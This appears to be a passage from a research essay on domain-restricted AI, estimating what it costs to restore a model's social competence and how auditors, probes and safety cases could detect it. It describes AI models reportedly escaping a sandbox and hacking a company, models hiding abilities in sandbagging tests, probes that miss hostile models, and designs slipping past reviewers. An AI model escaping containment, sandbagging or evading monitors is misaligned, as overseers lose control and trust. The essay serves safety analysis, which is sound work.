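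The amount of training needed to add social competence could vary widely. A few thousand well-chosen questions might be enough if the engineering model needs only a general procedure and can build on what it knows about physical systems. For a high estimate, suppose that a tenth of Llama 3.1 8B's pretraining text taught it about people. To match its unfiltered counterpart, Shilov and colleagues' filtered model needed about two-thirds as much biology text as the unfiltered model had seen. At the same ratio, the engineering model would need about a trillion tokens about people, which would cost about $165,000 in computing at the rate used earlier. That much training would teach it to predict everything people write about one another as well as an ordinary model does. Teaching it to fool a bank clerk should cost much less.

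## Who would have to pay the cost, and whether it would stop them

The cost of relearning prevents misuse only if it exceeds what a would-be misuser can or will spend. A student could not pay $165,000 to teach the engineering model about people, but a criminal gang might, and a large company could do so easily.

### How many people a higher price stops

Let F(c) be the share of would-be misusers who are unable or unwilling to pay the cost c. If a developer raises the cost from c₁ to c₂, the rise stops an additional share of

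F(c₂) − F(c₁)

Nobody seems to have measured F for restricted models, so the table uses invented figures to show how the formula works.

| Cost of relearning | Share who would not pay it (invented) |
|---|---|
| $5 | 10% |
| $80 | 14% |
| $500 | 25% |
| $6,250 | 60% |
| $100,000 | 95% |

Raising the cost from $5 to $80 stops only 4 per cent of would-be misusers, because most people who would spend $5 and a weekend on such a project would also spend $80. Raising it from $80 to $100,000 stops 81 per cent, partly because the increase is much larger in proportion. The starting cost matters too, since raising the cost from $6,250 to $100,000 stops 35 per cent, even though this is the same sixteenfold increase as from $5 to $80.

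A safeguard that makes relearning 16 times as expensive may stop few people or many, depending on the starting price and what they can afford.

The formula counts misusers rather than the harm they would do, and those who can pay the most may also be the most dangerous. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 would-be misusers would pay $5, that 50 of those 900 would also pay $100,000, and that each of these 50 would do 20 times as much harm as any of the others. Raising the cost from $5 to $100,000 would then stop 850 people but prevent only 46 per cent of the harm the 900 would have done.

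### People who download open weights

The formula also assumes that every misuser pays separately, but people who modify open weights often share the results. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 11,598 models without effective safeguards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People had downloaded 25 of them more than a million times each.

Suppose that each person who retrains the model has a 5 per cent chance of publishing it. If 50 people retrain it, the chance that at least one of them publishes it is about 92 per cent. If only two do, the chance is about 10 per cent. A cost that deters 95 per cent of a thousand people may therefore keep the retrained model from hardly anyone, because the remaining 50 will probably include someone who publishes it.

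The person who adds social competence to a model may not intend to misuse it. A hobbyist might teach the engineering model about people because its explanations are hard to follow, then upload the friendlier version to help other users. To protect open weights, the cost of adding social competence has to deter nearly all such people as well as misusers.

### People who steal closed weights

A thief who takes unpublished weights has already spent money or effort on the theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers on AI companies into five classes, which the research organisation RAND first defined in a 2024 report on stolen weights. The weakest is one person with limited expertise, several days and a budget of up to $1,000. The other four have budgets of up to $10,000, $1 million, $10 million and $1 billion.

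Any of these attackers could probably afford another $80 for relearning. A relearning cost of $165,000 is far more than the two weakest classes spend on a whole operation, but only about a sixth of what a criminal syndicate in the third class might spend. The cost would therefore matter mainly when an amateur steals the weights, perhaps because the developer has been careless.

It is harder to say whether the cost would stop disloyal employees, whom RAND puts in the same class as the syndicates because of their access rather than their money. An employee of an AI company might not be able to afford $165,000 of computing, but could sell the weights to someone who can. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that a thief who stole a training method without having the resources to use it would also sell it.

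The experts consulted thought that even the weakest attackers could use social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up information or access. A thief who got the weights by tricking an employee into revealing a password may not need a model that can trick people.

### Customers who can only prompt or use a fine-tuning service

A customer who can only send prompts usually pays by the token, so they pay again for the same instructions and examples in each new conversation. That is cheap for a single fraud but may not be for thousands. How much a model can learn from a prompt is probably a more serious limit.

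The customer can also ask for many replies and use only the best. Hackenburg and colleagues tried this with commercial models from OpenAI and xAI, using their reward model to choose. Choosing this way made the commercial models about 0.6 points more persuasive on average, compared with 2.3 points for the open models. They suggest that the commercial models' replies may have been too similar for the choice to matter much. Choosing among the engineering model's replies would achieve little if they were all tactless.

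A fine-tuning service lets customers retrain the model, but only on data the provider accepts. If the provider recognises and refuses chat logs, a customer with $1 million is blocked just like one with $80. The retrained model also normally stays on the provider's computers, so the customer cannot share it with others. Each misuser would therefore have to pay separately, as the formula assumes, although the provider's rules probably matter more than the price.

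### The developer

The cost of relearning is very unlikely to stop the developer, which already has the computers and engineers and probably still has the text it left out. Its decision depends almost entirely on whether it wants a socially competent model.

A higher cost may still change who inside the company makes that decision. One engineer could start an $80 run without asking anyone, but a $100,000 run would probably need a manager's approval. That would give the manager a chance to object if the company has promised to keep the model restricted.

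### Computation, data and skill

Relearning takes data and skill as well as computing. Maiwald and colleagues estimate the cost of O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning at $50, but they note that this assumes a suitable dataset is available. They also note that some people may not know how to fine-tune a language model.

Computing is the easiest of the three to buy, although its price rose in 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, the cost of renting an H100 processor had risen by 35 per cent since January, and the newer H200 by 160 per cent. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* gives one provider's H100 price as $4.50 an hour from October, up from $3.85. At $4.50, the highest cost estimate for Maiwald and colleagues' largest protein model would rise from $79 to $89, an increase that would deter few people who were willing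 to pay $79.

Data may be a much bigger obstacle in biology. O'Brien and colleagues cite a figure of $200,000, but that covered tests as well as training documents, so they estimate that good fine-tuning data would likely cost less, potentially tens of thousands of dollars. That is still hundreds of times the price of the computing. But only one group has to pay for the data if it then becomes available to others. The biology papers in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment came from a collection that other researchers had made available to registered users. As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues did not release the documents their filter had removed.

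A developer can leave social data such as novels out of a model's training, but anyone can still get novels from a library. Forums, advice columns, film scripts and psychology textbooks are also full of people explaining, persuading and misunderstanding one another. Biology data is expensive because experts have to write or select it, but millions of people have already written about each other for their own reasons, and a misuser can use much of that writing without paying anyone.

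Researchers have published data made for training persuasive models. In 2024, *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* introduced a dataset of 1.57 million pairs of texts from social media for teaching models to make a message more persuasive without changing its meaning. Training on such data and AI-written text made smaller models significantly more persuasive on automated tests. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which a model explains why one tweet is more persuasive than another. A small model trained on these explanations became more persuasive than models like GPT-4.

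The most useful social data may still be expensive, because it records how real people respond. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on 56,283 conversations with people whose opinions they measured. The conversations lasted about nine minutes each, or about 8,400 hours in total. If participants earned $12 an hour, their time alone would have cost about $100,000.

So O'Brien and colleagues' point about expert data may apply to someone who wants an exceptionally persuasive model, but much less to someone who only needs a passable one. Even the data on people's responses may be cheap for some, since a company with millions of users can collect it in the normal course of business, and so can a gang that already runs a fraudulent call centre.

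The skill required is the hardest part to estimate. Fine-tuning takes some technical knowledge, but a beginner can follow published instructions, hire someone, or ask a chatbot to write the code. Someone misusing the model also has to judge whether the training worked. In biology this may take an expert, but almost anyone can talk to a model and notice if it is rude or misses the point. Testing whether it could fool a suspicious bank clerk is harder, and trying it on real clerks risks attracting the police.

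### Cheaper ways to get the same result

A misuser has no reason to retrain the engineering model if something else does the job for less. Let r be the cost of relearning, s the cost of using a different model instead, and p the cost of pairing the restricted model with another one. The cost that matters is then the lowest of the three:

c = min(r, s, p)

Suppose pairing costs $500 in time and effort, and no other model will do. Based on the invented figures in the table, raising the cost of relearning from $80 to $100,000 would then stop only 11 per cent of would-be misusers, compared with 81 per cent if pairing were impossible. The rest of those who would have paid $80 would pair the models instead.

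Someone who only wants an AI to persuade people can use an ordinary chatbot for almost nothing. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people's opinions by nearly 12 points without extra training. A month after the first experiment, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's initial effect remained.

If a plan also needs engineering, the saboteur can use the two models together. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found that combined models completed harmful tasks far more often than either model did alone. They argue that combining models helps when the work has to run automatically or is beyond the person's own ability. A saboteur who knows nothing about turbines would benefit from the engineering model for the second reason.

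### Harm that needs both abilities in one system

Pairing a chatbot with an engineering model works best when a plan divides into separate steps. It is harder during a phone call to a turbine operator. If the operator asks an unexpected technical question, the chatbot has to consult the engineering model and put the answer into its own words within seconds. Software could pass the messages between the two models, so this may be more of a nuisance than a barrier.

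The strongest case for needing both abilities in one system is a task in which nearly every technical choice is also a choice about people, such as hiding a flaw in a turbine design where a particular reviewer is unlikely to look. Whoever hides it has to know which flaws would be dangerous, which can pass for good engineering, and what this reviewer tends to check. Two models, each with one ability, could exchange drafts, but each would have to judge suggestions it only half understood. No published experiment seems to compare such a pair with a single model that has both abilities.

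A dishonest engineer could use one system with both abilities to hide such a flaw, but the more important case is a model acting on its own, which was the original worry behind domain restriction. The formula doesn't apply there, because nobody outside is looking for the cheapest way to combine two models and the system has no budget that a higher price could exhaust. The system's chance of learning about people depends on what it can read, which other programs it can use, and whether it can influence its own training.

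Those limits can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test hacked into Hugging Face on their own (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*; Hindustan Times, *OpenAI Models Escaped and Hacked a Company in Cybersecurity Test Gone Wrong*). According to OpenAI, the models had broken out of a test environment that had no internet access.

The models relied on hacking, so a restricted model that knew enough about computers might do something similar without understanding people. Once online, it could ask an ordinary chatbot how to deal with people. So the developer would have to keep the restricted model away from other models as well as from data about people.

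### How long a high price lasts

A misuser who can't afford relearning today may be able to in a few years. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given capability falls about sixfold each year. If relearning followed this trend and the price of computing stayed the same, a cost of $100,000 would fall to $77 in four years. A LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests the rate may be 60-fold, although one commenter thought that was too high. At that rate, the cost would reach $77 in less than two years.

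Relearning may not become cheaper that fast. These estimates are for training new models, which benefit from better designs and pretraining. Someone who retrains an old model starts from its existing weights, so they gain only from better fine-tuning methods and data.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the price of using AI to reach a given test score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75 per cent on a difficult science test. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent. The price falls by about 66 per cent a quarter when models first reach a score, and by about 32 per cent a quarter two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of the yearly price decline that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and the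 level of performance.

A fall in the price of using AI makes it cheaper to have a chatbot write thousands of training conversations, or to use one alongside the engineering model, but it doesn't directly make fine-tuning cheaper.

A misuser may also be able to wait for a better general model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the leading models on several general measures. If the same is true of turbine engineering, the saboteur will soon be able to download a socially competent model that matches the restricted one at engineering. The restriction can then prevent this kind of misuse only while the restricted model is better at engineering than any general model available for download, no matter how hard it is to teach the restricted model social competence.

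## Whether relearning would be noticed, and what an audit can conclude

Relearning does less damage if somebody notices it in time. A developer who finds that the engineering model has learned social skills can stop using it, return to an earlier copy and re-examine its recent designs. The chance of noticing depends on how the model learned them and who can look.

### The traces of each route

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which anyone with both versions can quickly confirm by comparing the files. Finding out what the model learned takes more work. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) gave original models and their fine-tuned versions the same general text and listed the words that fine-tuning had made more likely. The list for a model trained on documents about baking and computer code included "cake" and "culinary". In models with planted biases, a single pass found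 words related to about a third of the biases.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports similar traces in the internal activity of 33 fine-tuned models. An AI agent with access to these traces was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the fine-tuning as one that could only chat with the models. But the models had learned something narrow, such as false facts about baking, and the researchers caution that such models may be a poor guide to broader training. Novels and chat logs cover almost every subject, so training on them may leave fainter traces. However, Kocher and colleagues' method still found relevant words when ordinary text outnumbered the specialised documents two to one.

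Other methods examine the weights directly. Before *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), nobody had compared them with methods based on internal activity, and the published scores came from tests too different for an auditor to tell which worked better.

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so an auditor who compares the weight files the next day will find no difference. It may not change much inside the model during the conversation either. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that prompts made models speak as historical figures without much change in how they internally represented truth, though some kinds of training did begin to change this. The main evidence of a prompt is its text, which an auditor can check only if somebody saved it.

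A model that looks up information about people through its tools leaves a record of its searches, opened files and messages to other programs, but the record doesn't show what the model worked out from them. The model loses what it learned when the conversation ends, unless it keeps notes or the developer later trains it on its own work. *Safety Cases* (2024), a report on how developers could justify claims that their systems are safe, gives an example of such training. An AI that cannot develop biological weapons might work out the missing steps after training on hundreds of conversations with biology professors.

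| How the model learns | What it leaves behind | Who can see it if the weights are closed | Who can see it if the weights are open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Changed weights, training data, a computing bill | The developer | The person who did it, and others if that person shares the model |
| A prompt | The text of the conversation | The developer, if it keeps logs | The person running the model |
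| Tools | Searches, files, messages, notes | The developer and, in part, the websites visited | The person running the model and, in part, the websites visited |

If somebody uploads a retrained version of a published model, anyone can compare it with the original, but by then the retrained version is also available to download. Someone who steals closed weights can retrain them in private, even if the developer discovers the theft.

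### Whether slower relearning gives more warning

Suppose a model learns about people gradually from the documents it reads at work, and each document gives its overseers a chance q of noticing. After n documents, the chance that they have noticed is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q, the overseers' chance of noticing the relearning at each document, is 1 per cent, they have a 63 per cent chance of noticing within 100 documents and a 99 per cent chance within 500. If one document is enough to make the model socially competent, their chance is only 1 per cent. So they could not count on slow learning to warn them if a prompt restored the skill at once. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues tested could use withheld biology as soon as it appeared in the prompt. If social skill came as easily, the developer would have to check every prompt before the model answered it.

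The formula also assumes that each check has an independent chance of success. If the overseers' test cannot detect this model's thoughts about people, repeating it will not help.

A large amount of training can be done quickly. Of the recoveries that Maiwald and colleagues measured, the one that needed the most computation took 12 to 20 processor-hours, which 20 processors could finish in about an hour. A company that offers fine-tuning is more likely to notice what is in the customer's data than how long the training takes. Needing a lot of training to relearn gives the most warning when the model learns slowly in the course of its work.

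### Recognising a thought about people

Garrabrant's monitoring argument assumes that researchers can learn to recognise a superintelligent system's thoughts about people but have no hope of telling honest ones from manipulative ones. Nobody can test either claim on a superintelligent system yet, but researchers have tried to read what current models represent about their users.

In 2024 Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal activity of Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. The best probes were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, then trained a simple classifier on the wording of the same conversations, without using a language model. It did about as well, so the probes' accuracy is weaker evidence than it seemed that the model forms a picture of its user. For age, both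 scored 98 per cent, and for gender the classifier scored 92 and the probe 94.

Chatbots playing each type of user wrote the conversations, and their wording revealed the type. As Garg points out, the probe scores therefore can't show whether the model represents its user.

The same kind of comparison can support a claim about what a network represents. Garg examined a network trained on the board game Othello, in which players flip each other's discs. A probe identified the state of a square 99 per cent of the time. A classifier given only the positions where players had placed their discs, and not which discs had since flipped, was right 81 per cent of the time, so the network evidently represented the flips.

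Overseers of the engineering model would need a similar baseline. If a clerk's email contains the word "worried", a probe might respond to the word even if the model does not represent how the clerk feels.

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence, because they both read and changed what models inferred about users. They asked three open models multiple-choice questions about 13 traits of the user in each conversation. They then compressed each model's internal state into 128 numbers, which let a copy of the model that had not seen the conversation reproduce the answers. Editing these numbers flipped 78 per cent of one model's answers about a chosen trait, compared with 13 per cent for random edits. In one example, changing the inferred income from middle to low made the model recommend cheaper travel. The targeted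 edits were not very precise, because they also flipped 37 per cent of answers about other traits.

Holmov and colleagues also tested probes trained on explicit statements about the user. On a scale where 1 is perfect, these scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar statements but only about 0.4 on natural conversations, where the team's own probes scored about 0.7. So a developer who tests an alarm only on obvious cases will greatly overestimate how well it works.

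All these language models had learned from vast amounts of human writing, so the researchers had good reason to expect them to represent people. But under Garrabrant's rule, overseers have to confirm that a model does not represent people, and if the alarm stays silent, that could mean either that the model knows nothing about people or that the alarm doesn't work. Overseers could teach a copy of the engineering model about people and see whether the alarm responds. This check would be useful but not conclusive, because a model that learned about people by itself might represent them differently.

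Evidence on telling honest from manipulative thinking is more limited. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) describes a probe that flagged a clearly deceptive model 96 per cent of the time but another hostile model only 33 per cent. "No hope" therefore seems too pessimistic for current models, but a developer could not rely on such a probe. Garrabrant's rule against all thinking about people still looks easier to enforce, if someone can build a reliable alarm.

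### Fine-tuning as a test of inability

An auditor can also test whether a model lacks social competence by trying to bring it out. *Safety Cases* describes a procedure in which people do the test tasks themselves, train the model on records of their work, and check whether it can then do the tasks. If the model still fails, that is evidence that it lacks the ability. The evidence is weaker if the training examples were too few or too similar, or if they showed a method that doesn't suit the model.

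Success is harder to interpret. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which one team trained five models, some of which hid their abilities during tests, and another team tried to identify which ones did. Training on a single correct answer restored full performance in every model that was hiding its abilities. But it sometimes also improved models that weren't, and even with this method the second team judged only two of the five models correctly.

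*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes elicitation, in which fine-tuning brings out latent knowledge, from teaching, in which it adds a new ability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the type of training does not settle which has happened. Fine-tuning on good enough examples can teach something new, while reinforcement learning may only strengthen what the model could already do.

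Donoway and colleagues propose measuring how much useful information the model absorbs from its training examples:

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L)

Here ℓᵢ is the model's error on example i just before it trains on that example, and L is the finished model's average error on new examples, both in bits. If the errors on four examples are 2.0, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2 bits, and the final error is 0.2 bits, the total is 3.2 bits. Eliciting a latent ability should take little information, because training only has to select among abilities the model already has.

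The total also depends on the training method, and the model may absorb much of the early information just by learning how to format its answers. A new ability might also take little information to teach if it follows a simple rule, as answering some false-belief questions does. So a low total would not prove that the engineering model already had theory of mind.

### Testing on facts left out of the retraining

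In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) found a clearer test of whether unlearning removes facts or only hides them. They could not use relearning time to answer this because they had no reliable baseline.

Researchers made models unlearn a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts and tested them on the rest. The facts had to be independent, in the way that knowing the World Health Organization dates from 1948 doesn't help anyone work out the year of the first Moon landing. If a model improves on the facts left out of the retraining, those facts were probably still in its weights, and the retraining has undone its tendency to withhold them.

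Deeb and Roger retrained each model on 628 multiple-choice questions and tested it on another 157. When the facts came from pretraining, the unlearned models recovered at least 88 per cent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. As a check, they trained a model on some invented birthdays it had never seen and tested it on the rest. Its best score was 31.2 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

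Improvement on this test is strong evidence of latent knowledge, but a lack of improvement is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because the retraining may have failed to bring it out.

### Adapting the test to theory of mind

The test doesn't work directly for theory of mind, because the questions are not independent. If a model trains on half of a set of false-belief stories and improves on the other half, it may have learned the procedure that answers them all. Deeb and Roger acknowledge the same problem for coding.

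An auditor could instead test independent facts about people, such as the meanings of idioms. Knowing that "spill the beans" means to reveal a secret gives no clue to what "kick the bucket" means. If training the engineering model on some idioms improved its performance on others, that would suggest it had already learned from ordinary human writing somewhere in its training data. It would not show whether the model can work out what Sally believes about her marble.

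To test the skill itself, the auditor needs a control model of the same size and design that has never seen human data. The auditor then gives both models the same training. Suppose, with invented figures, that both start at 30 per cent on questions about white lies. After training on 1,000 false-belief stories, the engineering model scores 70 per cent and the control 45. The stories alone do not account for the engineering model's extra 25 points. If the control had also reached 70, the result would give no reason to suspect latent knowledge.

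The auditor should test on a different kind of social question from the one used in training, so that a shortcut learned from the training stories could not explain a higher score. Both models could first practise the answer format on questions about valves and pumps.

Pretraining a control model like those of O'Brien and colleagues would cost about $62,000 in computing, and a careful auditor would want several pairs of models in case two differ by chance. The control would also have to learn to read from prose that teaches nothing about people, which the developer might have to generate from physical simulations. Smaller models would be cheaper, but their results may not hold for large ones.

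If the engineering model relearns slowly, it is less likely to have latent knowledge, but the auditor cannot rule it out. Another method might be faster, and Luo and colleagues found that earlier suppression of a skill can also slow relearning.

Fast relearning shows that the restriction offers little protection once the weights are public, but not whether the model already understood people when it produced its earlier designs. If an equally sized control model learns just as fast, the skill is probably easy to learn, and the test gives no reason to doubt those designs. If the engineering model learns much faster than a well-matched control, it probably had latent knowledge, and the auditor should re-examine the designs.

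### When a design stops being independent of its reviewers

Kumar and Garrabrant's argument for audits in *Thoughts on Human Models* no longer holds once information about what reviewers approve can influence the design, whether that information comes from the training data or from comments on earlier drafts.

Repeated rounds can weaken an audit even if the model knows nothing about people. Suppose the reviewers approve one bad design in ten, and the engineers submit another bad design after each rejection. If each decision is independent, the chance that the reviewers have approved at least one bad design is 10 per cent after one submission and 52 per cent after seven. A second panel that took no part in those rounds could catch most of the bad designs that got through, provided it did not tend to miss the same flaws as the first.

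A record of training data and weight changes would help an auditor establish what the model could have learned. A developer can also calculate a short code, called a hash, from the model's weights. The hash almost certainly changes if any of the weights change. If the developer publishes it before the project begins, the auditor can later check that the model under test has the same weights. Rerunning the model with the recorded prompts and settings could then confirm that it produced the design.

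The record alone could not establish independence, because a list of documents does not show what the model learned from them. The record would also have to include every prompt, tool use and rejected draft, and the auditor would have to trust the developer not to leave anything out. Together with a relearning test on the same version, a complete record could support the narrower claim that nobody found a way the model could have learned what would impress these reviewers.

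### Inability arguments in safety cases

An auditor's findings can become part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* illustrates the possible arguments with reasons why a robber won't steal a diamond. An inability argument is like saying that the robber is an infant, and a control argument is like saying that he is in jail. For an AI, an inability argument has to hold even if the developer publishes the weights and removes every restriction. A control argument depends on those restrictions, so it requires secure weights.

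*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) reported that developers were relying mainly on inability arguments and usually supported them with tests of what a model could do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that these arguments would become less important as systems gained dangerous abilities. Domain restriction might keep them useful for longer, because a system could become very good at engineering and still fail every test of manipulation. Its engineering ability could also be dangerous and would need a separate argument.

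Even if the engineering model's ignorance of people would cost about $80 to undo, the same as for Maiwald and colleagues' largest protein model, the developer could still make a good case that the deployed system cannot manipulate its operators. The developer would have to keep the weights secure, control all fine-tuning and show that neither prompts nor tools can supply the skill. This is partly what *Safety Cases* calls a control argument, because the model remains incapable only while the developer prevents others from training it. The developer would also have to test the model again after any change to its weights or tools.

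The same evidence does not support an inability claim about published weights. The test in *Safety Cases* is whether a model would still fail after fine-tuning, and this one would succeed for $80, less than a tenth of the $1,000 available to the weakest attackers in RAND's classification. *Safety Cases* also recommends showing that the system is far from having the dangerous ability, and $80 of fine-tuning is a very small margin of safety.

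Maiwald and colleagues suggest that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the data for retraining them. They are encouraged by evidence that this could work for data on particular virus families, but novels, which could be used to retrain a model on human-related data, are too widely available to control.
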